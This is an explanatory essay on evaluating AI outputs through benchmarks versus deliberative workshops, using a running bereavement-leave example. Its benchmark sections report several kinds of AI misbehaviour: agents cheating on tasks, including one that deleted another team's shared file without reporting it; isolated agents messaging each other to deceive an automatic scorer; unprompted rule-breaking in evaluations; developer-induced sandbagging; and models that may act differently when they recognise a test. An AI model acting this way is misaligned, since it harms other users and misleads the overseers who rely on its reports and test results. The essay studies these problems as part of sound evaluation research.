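# Judging AI outputs by group discussion and by benchmark

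## What are benchmarks and deliberative workshops?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators run it the same way on every AI model they want to compare, and each model gets a score. A deliberative workshop is a facilitated session in which several people judge and discuss AI outputs. It produces judgements with reasons, and sometimes unresolved disagreements. Few studies have used both methods on the same outputs, so most claims about their relative merits are inferences from separate studies.

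An invented example shows how the two differ. A man tells a chatbot that his employer gives five days of bereavement leave, that he took three of them when his father died, and that he wants a short message asking his manager for the rest, starting on Monday. The chatbot replies (this text is invented too):

> I would like to take my remaining two days of bereavement leave on Monday and Tuesday. I will be reachable by phone both days if anything urgent comes up. Thank you for your understanding.

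The arithmetic is right and the message is ready to send. It also includes an offer to be reachable by phone, which the man never asked the chatbot to make.

### The parts of a benchmark

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. In AI, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that represents one or more tasks. A task is a problem in the form of inputs and the outputs that should answer them. Here, the input is a request for a workplace message and the output is the message. The test dataset is a collection of such inputs, separate from the training data, and it usually pairs each input with the desired output. The metric is the rule for measuring how well the model did, and it normally produces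 a single number. The request about bereavement leave might be one of 500 items, and the metric might be accuracy, the share of items the model gets right.

People design every benchmark, but they don't always take part in the test. Eriksson and colleagues call a benchmark automated, or quantitative, if people set the tasks, data and metrics in advance and have no role in the test itself. In a qualitative benchmark, people act as judges or interrogators during the test.

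The simplest way to score an output is to check it against an answer key. For the leave message, the key might read "asks for two days". A program finds that request in the message and awards the point. The same text always gets the same score, and running the program costs almost nothing. The phone offer doesn't affect the score because it isn't in the key.

The second option is human ratings. Three people separately rate the message's helpfulness from 1 to 5. They give it 4, 2 and 4, and the evaluators record the average, 3.33.

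The third scorer is a model judge, a language model that scores the outputs of AI systems. This method is also known as LLM-as-a-judge. Evaluators give the judge the request, the reply and usually a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. If the rubric covers the number of days, the tone and the length, the judge could well give the reply a 5.

Language models became common as judges because answer keys don't work for writing, where an essay or an email has many acceptable versions. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that human evaluators are ideal for such work but are expensive and hard to replicate. RAND, the American research institute, likewise cites the cost and slowness of expert graders as its reason for comparing five ways to have a language model grade against a rubric. Jabbour and colleagues list several faults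 of model judges: a preference for certain styles, a possible bias when the same model both writes and judges, and trouble with very long texts or very detailed rubrics.

Official guidance therefore recommends checking the model judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators compare a judge's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that the decision to automate creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily, which in the leave message would be the number of days. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the American standards agency, says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation but are particularly useful to organisations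 short of time, expertise or money.

### The same reply in a workshop

Suppose the three raters now meet. A payroll clerk and a teacher each gave the message 4, and a hospice volunteer gave it 2. A facilitator asks each for a justification, meaning the reason behind the judgement.

The clerk says the message gets the entitlement right and a manager could approve it in ten seconds. The volunteer objects to the second sentence because the man is grieving and asked for leave, but the chatbot has offered that he will be on call. She worries that he may send the message without noticing. The teacher admits she was reading for tone and skipped over that sentence, and she lowers her score to 3. The clerk had already noticed the offer and stays at 4, because people in his office always add a line like that and the man can delete it. The volunteer stays at 2.

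The scores end at 4, 2 and 3, so the average has moved only from 3.33 to 3. The larger gain is that the organisers now know the clerk and the teacher gave their original 4s for different reasons. The clerk had weighed the phone offer and approved of it, while the teacher had missed it, so their matching scores did not show agreement about the offer. The facilitator also has a residual disagreement to record, meaning one that remains after discussion, about whether a helpful reply may make offers on the user's behalf.

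A real workshop would cover more than one message and would need a good deal of planning, which a later section describes.

### From a vague quality to a score

Helpfulness is a construct, meaning a quality that an evaluation is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, unlike the number of words in a message. Validity is how well an evaluation measures the construct it is meant to measure, and reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated. The answer key for the leave message is about as reliable as an instrument can be, and it is a reasonable measure of whether the model can subtract three from five, but it is a poor measure of helpfulness.

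Political scientists have long worried about this gap because they have to score countries on qualities such as democracy. Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) gives a framework that separates disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how well somebody has measured it. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this framework to generative AI, with three steps from an idea to a measurement.

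*Systematization* turns the vague construct into an explicit definition tied to things people can observe. The running example in Wallach and colleagues is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then lists the patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and states how the patterns combine into a measurement, in this case by summing their occurrences.

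*Operationalization* turns the definition into a procedure. Researchers must choose who will look for the patterns. They can use sociolinguists, who know how language works; members of the groups, who know how it feels; or crowdworkers, who cost the least. They must also write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators, run pilot studies and set the rule for combining the counts.

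*Application* means choosing which actual outputs to collect and then using that procedure on them. Samples from ordinary use and samples that hostile users produced on purpose are useful for answering different questions.

Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often seem to jump from a vague idea to a procedure for measuring it. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, which gave only general definitions of a stereotype. Crowdworkers had to use their own ideas about, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype, so each worker in effect chose a definition that nobody else could inspect.

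For the leave message, the two methods put human judgement in different places:

| Step | The question | In a benchmark | In a workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematization | Does "helpful" rule out unrequested offers? | Designers settle it beforehand, sometimes without noticing | Participants can argue about it, with the message in front of them |
| Operationalization | What procedure will produce the judgement? | Designers write a key, a rating form or a rubric | Organisers choose the people, the outputs and the questions |
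| Application | How good is this message? | A program, a model judge or separate raters score it | Participants judge it, explain themselves and may revise |

The clerk and the volunteer agree about what the message contains but disagree about how to define helpfulness. Their disagreement belongs to systematization, although it came up while they were scoring. The teacher's oversight was an error in application, and one remark corrected it. Averaging the three scores treats both kinds of difference the same way.

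Wallach and colleagues see a practical advantage in keeping the steps apart. Users, policymakers and members of marginalised groups can join an argument about a definition, but few people outside the field can engage with a classifier or a scoring script. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that participants usually join only at the end, to rate the outputs. Johnson and colleagues instead began with workshops to define what makes an image of a cultural object appropriate, and then explored whether a model judge could do the scoring. The two methods can therefore be combined, with a workshop supplying the definition that an automated test uses.

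### Aggregation and deliberation

Any evaluation with more than one rater needs a way to handle disagreement. Aggregation combines the raters' separate judgements by vote or average, without discussion. In deliberation, the raters first exchange reasons and can then change their judgements or keep them.

Even aggregation involves a choice. The scores 4, 2 and 4 have a mean of 3.33, but a median of 4 and a majority for 4, so the volunteer's objection shows only in the mean. NAAIMES likewise argues that when a model attempts one item repeatedly, taking the mean or the majority affects what evaluators are measuring, so they should choose the rule to suit the construct and write it down.

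Aggregation keeps the judgements independent. If raters make unrelated mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel out, and no confident speaker can sway the others. But the raters' reasons stay hidden. Deliberation reveals those reasons and gives people a chance to catch an oversight, as the teacher did, but after ten minutes of discussion the three scores are no longer independent evidence. The average would still have moved if the volunteer had been persuasive but wrong.

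In some projects, raters discuss only the items they scored differently, to settle on one label for each. This process, called adjudication, suits a team building an answer key, which needs one entry per item. It suits the clerk and the volunteer less well, because a single label would hide what they disagree about.

### How evaluators measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the number of items on which two raters gave the same judgement, divided by the number they both judged. The figure is easy to understand, but careless rating can easily inflate it. If nearly all the replies are good, two raters who tick "helpful" without reading will agree nearly all the time.

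Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives it, is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the agreement that the raters reached and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters sort 100 replies into "helpful" and "unhelpful". Both say "helpful" for 85 replies and "unhelpful" for 5, and they split on the remaining 10, five in each direction. Their observed agreement, Po, is 0.90. Each rater used "helpful" 90 times, so by chance they would both say "helpful" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "unhelpful" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is therefore 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each rater had used each label 50 times and they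 had still agreed on 90 replies, Pe would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

The raw percentage overstates agreement, and some critics say kappa understates it. *Assessing human–nature connection*, which describes a tool for auditing wetlands, reports both figures for that reason.

For numerical scores, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random noise. The *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* adopts a guideline by Koo and Li, under which values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

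Different versions of the intraclass correlation can give different values for the same scores. Suppose the volunteer scored every reply exactly two points below the teacher. The consistency version would be perfect because the difference is constant, but the absolute-agreement version would be lower because their scores never match. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen show in *Intraclass correlation* (2019) that a gap between the two versions points to a systematic bias between raters. Neither kappa nor the intraclass correlation is meaningful for the leave message alone, because both need many items to show how each rater uses the scale.

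### Why high agreement does not show validity

All of these statistics measure reliability. If the volunteer had been ill that day, the clerk and the teacher would have agreed perfectly on a 4, even though one of them had missed the sentence that mattered. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), researchers often mistakenly assume that ratings are valid because diverse people rated the items reliably under clear rules.

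In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Some edits altered only the surface, such as the order of clauses or the formatting. Others changed the right answer, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into "improves performance in all basins". Human annotators, not another model, decided which edits changed the right answer. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge can be consistent because it doesn't respond to changes.

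These figures depend partly on the choice of cut-off. Chen and colleagues collected graded scores and compared the judges at cut-offs where each was stable at least 90% of the time; a looser cut-off would make a judge more sensitive and less stable. The study also covers only one construct, overclaiming in science, but its logical point is more general. A judge that returned the same verdict for everything would pass every test of stability, so stability alone cannot establish that a judge responds to the construct.

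Agreement with human labels is better evidence, but a judge could match a fair number of those labels without measuring the quality the humans had in mind. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of the replies, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

Several judges can also share one error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work together and a model judge looks for hallucinations, false statements that an agent presents as true. The judge had to decide whether a statement was incompatible with the facts. An agent that reported a teammate's mistake had to mention the mistake, and the judge counted this as a hallucination. Labels from three capable judges produced the same error when scored the same way. A better judge would not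 have helped, because the question did not match what the study meant to measure. The error also biased the result, because it affected one side of the study's comparison more than the other.

Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere, and Wallach and colleagues regard a check against labelled data as only one narrow form of it. For the leave message, an evaluator could check whether the helpfulness scores merely follow politeness or length (discriminant validity), and whether they predict something outside the test, such as how often people send a draft without rewriting it (predictive validity). Bereaved people could say whether the definition leaves out something they care about (content validity). Even after these checks, a measure that works for office emails may fail for medical advice. According to the software engineering guidelines, often the best researchers can do is argue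 why their judges, rules and constructs should produce valid ratings.

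## What do automated benchmarks do well, and where do they mislead?

A developer can repeat a benchmark each week and compare the results because the items and the scoring rule stay fixed. Eriksson and colleagues note that AI companies run benchmarks throughout a model's development because they are fairly quick and cheap. Benchmarks can also cover many models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and they mention a public leaderboard with scores for 4,576 models. Some benchmark runs are expensive, though. By one estimate that Eriksson and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

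### The margin of error on a score

Benchmarks also have a sampling error that anyone can calculate. The items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a model that gets 80% of 1,000 items right, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% margin is 1.96 times as wide, so the result is 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

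Suppose a second model scores 82% on the same items. Evaluators can then compare the two models item by item. If only the second model was right on 40 items, only the first was right on 20, and they had the same result on the other 940, the margin on the two-point lead is 1.5 points, so the lead is probably real. If the models had answered separate sets of items, the margin would be about 3.4 points, and the lead could easily be luck. These calculations require independent observations, so they don't suit scores that raters changed after talking to one another, unless the evaluators count each group as one observation.

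In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The margin of 2.5 points also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on two runs. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for computing error bars, warns that this difference can exceed the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times helps, but the repeats don't count as new questions. If the 1,000 answers came from 200 questions asked five times each, and the model was always right or always wrong on a given question, the true sample size would be 200 and the margin would be 5.5 points. *evalci* cites work in which the corrected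 standard errors were more than three times the usual ones.

The formula also assumes that the items represent the task. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Adding more AIME questions would narrow the margin of error, but the exam still wouldn't test larger numbers.

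An average also doesn't show how bad the errors were. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. They asked it 20 times for a program to analyse the competition's 7,700 datasets. Three programs failed to run, eight were about as accurate as the middling human entries, and two were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations. A single attempt would have shown little of this spread, and a right-or-wrong score would have hidden the size of the errors. With right-or-wrong scoring in the bereavement-leave example, a message that asked for three days instead of two would lose the same point as one that announced the man's resignation.

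### Twenty models on one test

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

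This comparison would be impractical for a workshop. Testing 20 models on 25 scenarios, with five repeats, takes at least 2,500 runs, and a group that spent ten minutes on each run would need more than 400 hours.

A benchmark's ranking of models with similar scores is much less certain than the gap between the top and bottom models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That rate also depends on someone's decision to define deleting the file as cheating rather than carelessness.

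### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. Each item describes a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects and supplies the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it, and gets the point only if the fix passes all of them. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from an older one. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 items, with three engineers per item, and OpenAI kept 500. The score became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

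In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some tests reject correct solutions, and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

The evidence about the tests comes from an audit of 138 items that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the items. In one item, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working fix with any other name would fail. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three even though the description covered only one.

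OpenAI chose items that its model found hard, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still means that about 82 of the 500 items are faulty. A model that failed those and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement was in the faulty items.

The other problem is contamination, which happens when test items or their answers end up in a model's training data. The SWE-bench projects are public, and many companies train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each item. All three could reproduce some of the fixes or descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both when given only an item's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked them to the other models, so another model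 checked the strongest cases for this.

The two faults make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it. A model that had never seen the fix would have had to guess the name. On such items, the benchmark rewards exposure to the answers, and OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure.

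OpenAI now recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases. Epoch AI, a research group, labels the old benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It runs only the 484 items that it has validated on its own computers, so two scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different sets of items.

Keeping items secret, as Gray Swan does, protects against contamination. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the answer key, and keys need checking.

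### Faulty answer keys and BenchGuard

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which uses language models to audit benchmarks. For each task, a model receives the instruction, the reference solution, the scoring program and the settings of the software environment. It checks whether they are consistent and lists suspected defects, with evidence and a confidence rating for each. Human experts then decide which defects are real.

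ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, had been through several rounds of human review, including checks by nine subject experts. BenchGuard still found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. One instruction specified a file called "ecg_1000hz.csv" for analysis, but the reference solution used a different file. Another required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring program searched the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an AI that followed the instruction exactly would fail.

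Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a task fixate on their own solution, so they don't notice what they left out of the instruction. That would explain why careful reviewers miss such errors, but the study did not test this explanation.

The 12 defects can't be used to estimate how many others the tool missed, because the tool found all 12 itself. A second benchmark, BIXBench, is a better test because experts working separately had corrected 17 of 50 biology tasks. Tu and colleagues divided these corrections into 24 issues. Five models working as a group found 20 of them (83.3%), and the whole audit cost less than $15. The rate of false alarms is harder to judge, since a finding that matches no expert correction could be a mistake or a defect the experts overlooked.

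BenchGuard covers only tasks with a definite output and a procedure for checking it, and excludes open-ended conversation. It could detect that the answer key for the leave message had the wrong number of days, but it could not determine whether a helpful reply may promise that the man will answer his phone.

### Scores that track the wrong quality

A benchmark with a correct answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks in their review defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers had to interpret the papers, and on 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.52.

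Desai and colleagues used the scores themselves to check whether benchmarks measure what they claim to. They grouped 56 benchmarks by the quality each was meant to measure and compared how they ranked models. Two benchmarks that both measure social bias should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and their rankings should differ more from the ranking on a test of reasoning.

Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked models differently. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same ability. Sometimes a test's format mattered more than its subject. Two multiple-choice tests, for instance, could resemble each other more than two tests that measured the same quality.

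BBQ, a widely used test of social bias in answers to questions, is the clearest example of a misleading benchmark. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they launch a model, so a company could appear to have reduced its model's bias when it had only improved the model's reasoning.

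When two safety benchmarks agree only weakly, one of them may be bad, or both may be sound measures of different things that share a name. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that correlations alone can't distinguish these cases. Someone has to read the test items and argue about what "safety" should mean.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and grouped their criticisms of benchmarks into nine reasons for caution, from poor documentation to commercial pressure. They discuss, for example, the finding that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general ability, which lets developers present ordinary progress as progress on safety. They found publications by following citations from well-known critical papers, and included only work mainly about the faults of benchmarks. Their review therefore shows what kinds of fault exist, but Bean and colleagues give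 a better idea of how common some of them are.

### Models that recognise a test

While working on the "edit_only" item, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model had detected that a program would score its work. That sentence alone does not show that it worked any differently as a result, and a coding exercise with a precise description is easy to recognise. But a model may behave better or worse when it detects a test, and its scores, though accurate for tests, would then be a misleading guide to how it behaves in everyday use.

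Other models have tried to cheat on tests. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts cases in which models broke the rules of an evaluation without being prompted to. AISI treats these counts as minimums because the automated monitor that searched records of the models' actions can miss cases. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

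Developers can also make benchmark results misleading on purpose. Eriksson and colleagues discuss research on "sandbagging", in which a developer programs a model to do badly on particular tests. Developers could have a reason to do this, because the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which models pose systemic risks and so face stricter rules.

A benchmark can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Keeping the items secret does not prevent this, because a model can recognise an unfamiliar item as a test. Repeating the benchmark would not reveal the problem either, because a model that always behaves differently under test will get a steady score. Evaluators would need to compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use. A workshop that judged only staged conversations would have the same weakness as the benchmark.

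### MoReBench and the scoring of reasons

Most benchmarks score only a model's answer, not the reasoning behind it. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest attempt so far to score the reasoning as well. It covers moral dilemmas, where people can defend more than one conclusion.

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios. Some are about everyday life, such as whether to force yourself to eat a bad meal that a friend cooked out of kindness, and in others an AI must act by itself. For each scenario, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The 23,018 criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them clearly and logically, and leads to helpful and harmless advice.

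Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one should get 100, and the exact opposite should get 0. A rubric for the leave message might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the message meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the two remaining days | +3 | Yes |
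| Is ready to send | +2 | Yes |
| Thanks the manager | +1 | Yes |
| Makes an offer the user didn't request | −2 | Yes |

The message loses two of the 8 available points for the unwanted offer, so it scores 75. (The equation printed in the paper counts a failed criterion as −1 instead of 0, which doesn't match the description and would make the lowest score −100.) The hospice volunteer might give the last criterion a weight of −3, for a score of 67, while the payroll clerk would leave it out, for a score of 100. The rubric shows why the message got its score, but the volunteer and the clerk disagree about how much the offer should count, and the rubric's author has already decided that.

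A model judge decides whether each response meets each criterion. Two experts separately graded a sample of responses, agreeing with a kappa of 0.75, and the researchers compared each candidate judge with one expert's labels. They used an F1 score, which penalises both missed criteria and false matches, and took each judge's lowest result across several groups of responses. They chose GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76.3 and cost $1.91, over the best judge, which scored 77.5 and cost $156. GPT-oss-120b is also one of the models being graded, which could have biased the results, though its own scores are unremarkable.

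The most impressive check tested whether the rubrics favor one verdict over another. For 30 dilemmas, some experts wrote good arguments for one conclusion and others wrote good arguments for the opposite one. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The rubrics do not seem to depend heavily on which side an argument takes, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a bias of several points. The scores also separated arguments that experts had written to be good, middling or poor.

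The main results in the full paper, *MOREBENCH* (2025), come from "thinking traces", the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Across 14 models, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those on logical reasoning. (These are averages of the paper's figures for individual models; its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) Scores correlated only weakly (−0.25 to 0.22) with results on four popular benchmarks of user preference, general knowledge and reasoning, mathematics, and coding. This is some evidence that MoReBench measures something the others miss, but a noisy measure would also correlate weakly with them.

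Length is a more serious complication, because a longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers compared models by size in five model families, and the largest model did not come first in any of them on the plain score. When they calculated a second score that penalises length, the largest model came first in four of the five. Much of the difference in plain scores could therefore come from how much the models write down, rather than from bigger models reasoning worse about morality.

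The traces are imperfect evidence. For closed models such as GPT-5, they are usually summaries of the reasoning. The plain scores for traces and final answers were only weakly correlated (0.21), so a model whose trace scores well may still give the user a poorly reasoned answer.

### Which faults of ETHICS does MoReBench repair?

ETHICS is an older benchmark and probably the most cited one for testing the moral abilities of language models. Its labels come from crowdworkers. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both have training in academic philosophy, checked 100 items from each of the benchmark's three theory-based categories.

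They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the utilitarianism items, which ask which of two scenarios is more pleasant. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and a philosopher has no special authority on what is pleasant. Their other objections are stronger. They found that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of those on deontology, the family of theories built around duties, lacked the context needed for an answer. Another 18% of the deontology items didn't test ethics, because anyone who knew what was physically impossible could answer them.

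They also argue that ETHICS misrepresents the theories. It tests deontology with rules, utilitarianism with pleasure and virtue ethics with character traits, but each theory accounts for all three. A rule utilitarian, for example, also follows rules, but chooses them for their consequences. The theories differ in their reasons for following a rule, which a benchmark can't detect if it scores only the answer.

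| Fault in ETHICS | What MoReBench does | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful labels from crowdworkers | Experts write and review criteria, with no single correct verdict | Partly |
| Missing context | Scenarios average 195 words | Largely |
| Items that need no moral reasoning | Criteria address the considerations in each dilemma | Largely |
| Confusion between theories | A separate set of 150 examples has rubrics for five precisely defined theories | Largely |
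| Knowing a theory is different from acting morally | Some scenarios put the AI in the role of the decision-maker | No |

The last fault remains because a model that writes well about a dilemma may still act badly in one. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin point out that psychologists have had more success studying moral thought than moral behaviour, even in people.

The labels are only partly repaired because they still depend on the judgement of particular experts. More than half of the 53 experts were from the United States, and nearly three-quarters were men. People affected by a dilemma might want different criteria, and a workshop could ask them to write some. The second expert's review also ends in one agreed list, so a user of the benchmark can't see where the two experts differed. The kappa of 0.75 doesn't show this either. It measures whether experts agree that a response meets a given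 criterion, and two experts working separately might still have written quite different lists of criteria.

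## Why might judging an AI output take interpretation?

Experts had to interpret each MoReBench dilemma and decide what mattered in it before a model judge could score anything. Some researchers argue that evaluators can't avoid this kind of interpretation when they measure a quality that depends on what an output means to people. Their argument comes from philosophy and anthropology, where the standard example is a wink.

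### Thin and thick description

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each quickly close their right eye, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, points out that a camera would record the same movement for both. Ryle added a third boy, who mocks the wink by copying it clumsily and may practise at home in front of a mirror. A *thin description* of any of these boys is that he is rapidly closing his right eye. A *thick description* includes the meaning of the act, so it distinguishes between the twitch, the signal, the parody and the rehearsal.

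To wink is to close an eye on purpose among people who share a code in which that counts as a signal, so the meaning of the boy's wink isn't hidden in his head. Susen (2024), in an article also titled *The Interpretation of Cultures*, explains that Geertz wanted to describe the shared code rather than uncover anyone's private intentions. Ryle held a similar view of behaviour in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he thought behaviourists had too narrow an idea of what people can observe. Anyone who knows football can see a player score a goal, though a list of the player's muscle movements would not mention a goal. Other people who know the code can therefore check a thick description.

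Geertz's own example is a story from Morocco in 1912. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Cohen and a Berber sheikh then seized the flock of the robbers' tribe, which agreed to pay him 500 sheep in damages. This was a proper settlement under the local trade pact, but the French soldiers nearby took Cohen for a spy working with rebels, jailed him and confiscated the sheep. Everyone agreed that Cohen had the sheep but disagreed about what that meant.

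Similarly, the payroll clerk sees the phone offer in the bereavement-leave message as a routine courtesy, but the hospice volunteer sees it as an intrusion on a grieving man's leave.

### The argument in steps

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, apply Ryle's distinction to AI, drawing on workshops where South Asian participants judged AI-generated images of their own cultures. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

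1. Evaluators want to measure some qualities, such as cultural appropriateness, that depend on what an output means to people.
2. What an output means depends on its context, so the same words or picture can mean different things in different settings.
3. A thin score depends only on features that stay the same in every setting, such as which words or objects the output contains.
4. A thin score will therefore be the same in two settings even if the output is appropriate in only one of them.
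5. So to measure such a quality, somebody has to interpret the output in its context.

Two of the participants' complaints show why some judgments take interpretation and others don't. Sri Lanka has only one Lotus Tower, so a picture of it is either right or wrong, and an automated test could check it. In Pakistan, participants objected that everyone in a group of pictures had a beard. A program that checked each picture for factual errors would have found nothing wrong, because any one of the bearded men could have been real, but together they suggested a Western stereotype of Pakistanis.

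Qadri and colleagues sort such complaints into five kinds: incorrect objects, missing objects, details from the wrong subculture, elements that don't belong together, and unwelcome connotations. They hypothesize that thin tests work best for incorrect objects and become less suitable as the judgement depends more on social knowledge, but this still needs testing.

The third step is the weakest because benchmark scores don't have to be thin. Designers can put the context into the test item. For example, they could specify that the man is grieving and that his office expects staff on leave to answer the phone, and write the scoring criteria to match. A thin feature can also be a good proxy in a narrow setting. For example, a camera would count winks quite accurately at a card table where nobody has a twitch.

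Judging an AI output therefore takes interpretation at some stage, but who does it and when can vary. A benchmark's designers can do it once, in advance, as MoReBench's experts did. Their scores become unreliable when someone uses them in a setting the designers never considered.

### Situatedness, plurality and ambiguity

Hermeneutics is the study of how people interpret things and what makes an interpretation legitimate. In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) use it to criticise the assumption, common in AI benchmarks, that each task has one right answer. Their article is theoretical and reports no experiment. It names three challenges in evaluating AI-generated text or images.

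*Situatedness* means that an output has meaning only in context. A reader today relates to *Huckleberry Finn* differently than a 19th-century American reader did. Kommers and colleagues conclude that evaluators should identify the perspective a model offers and not treat it as neutral.

*Plurality* means that several interpretations can be valid at once, because communities make sense of the world differently. One community may see bias where another sees its own values.

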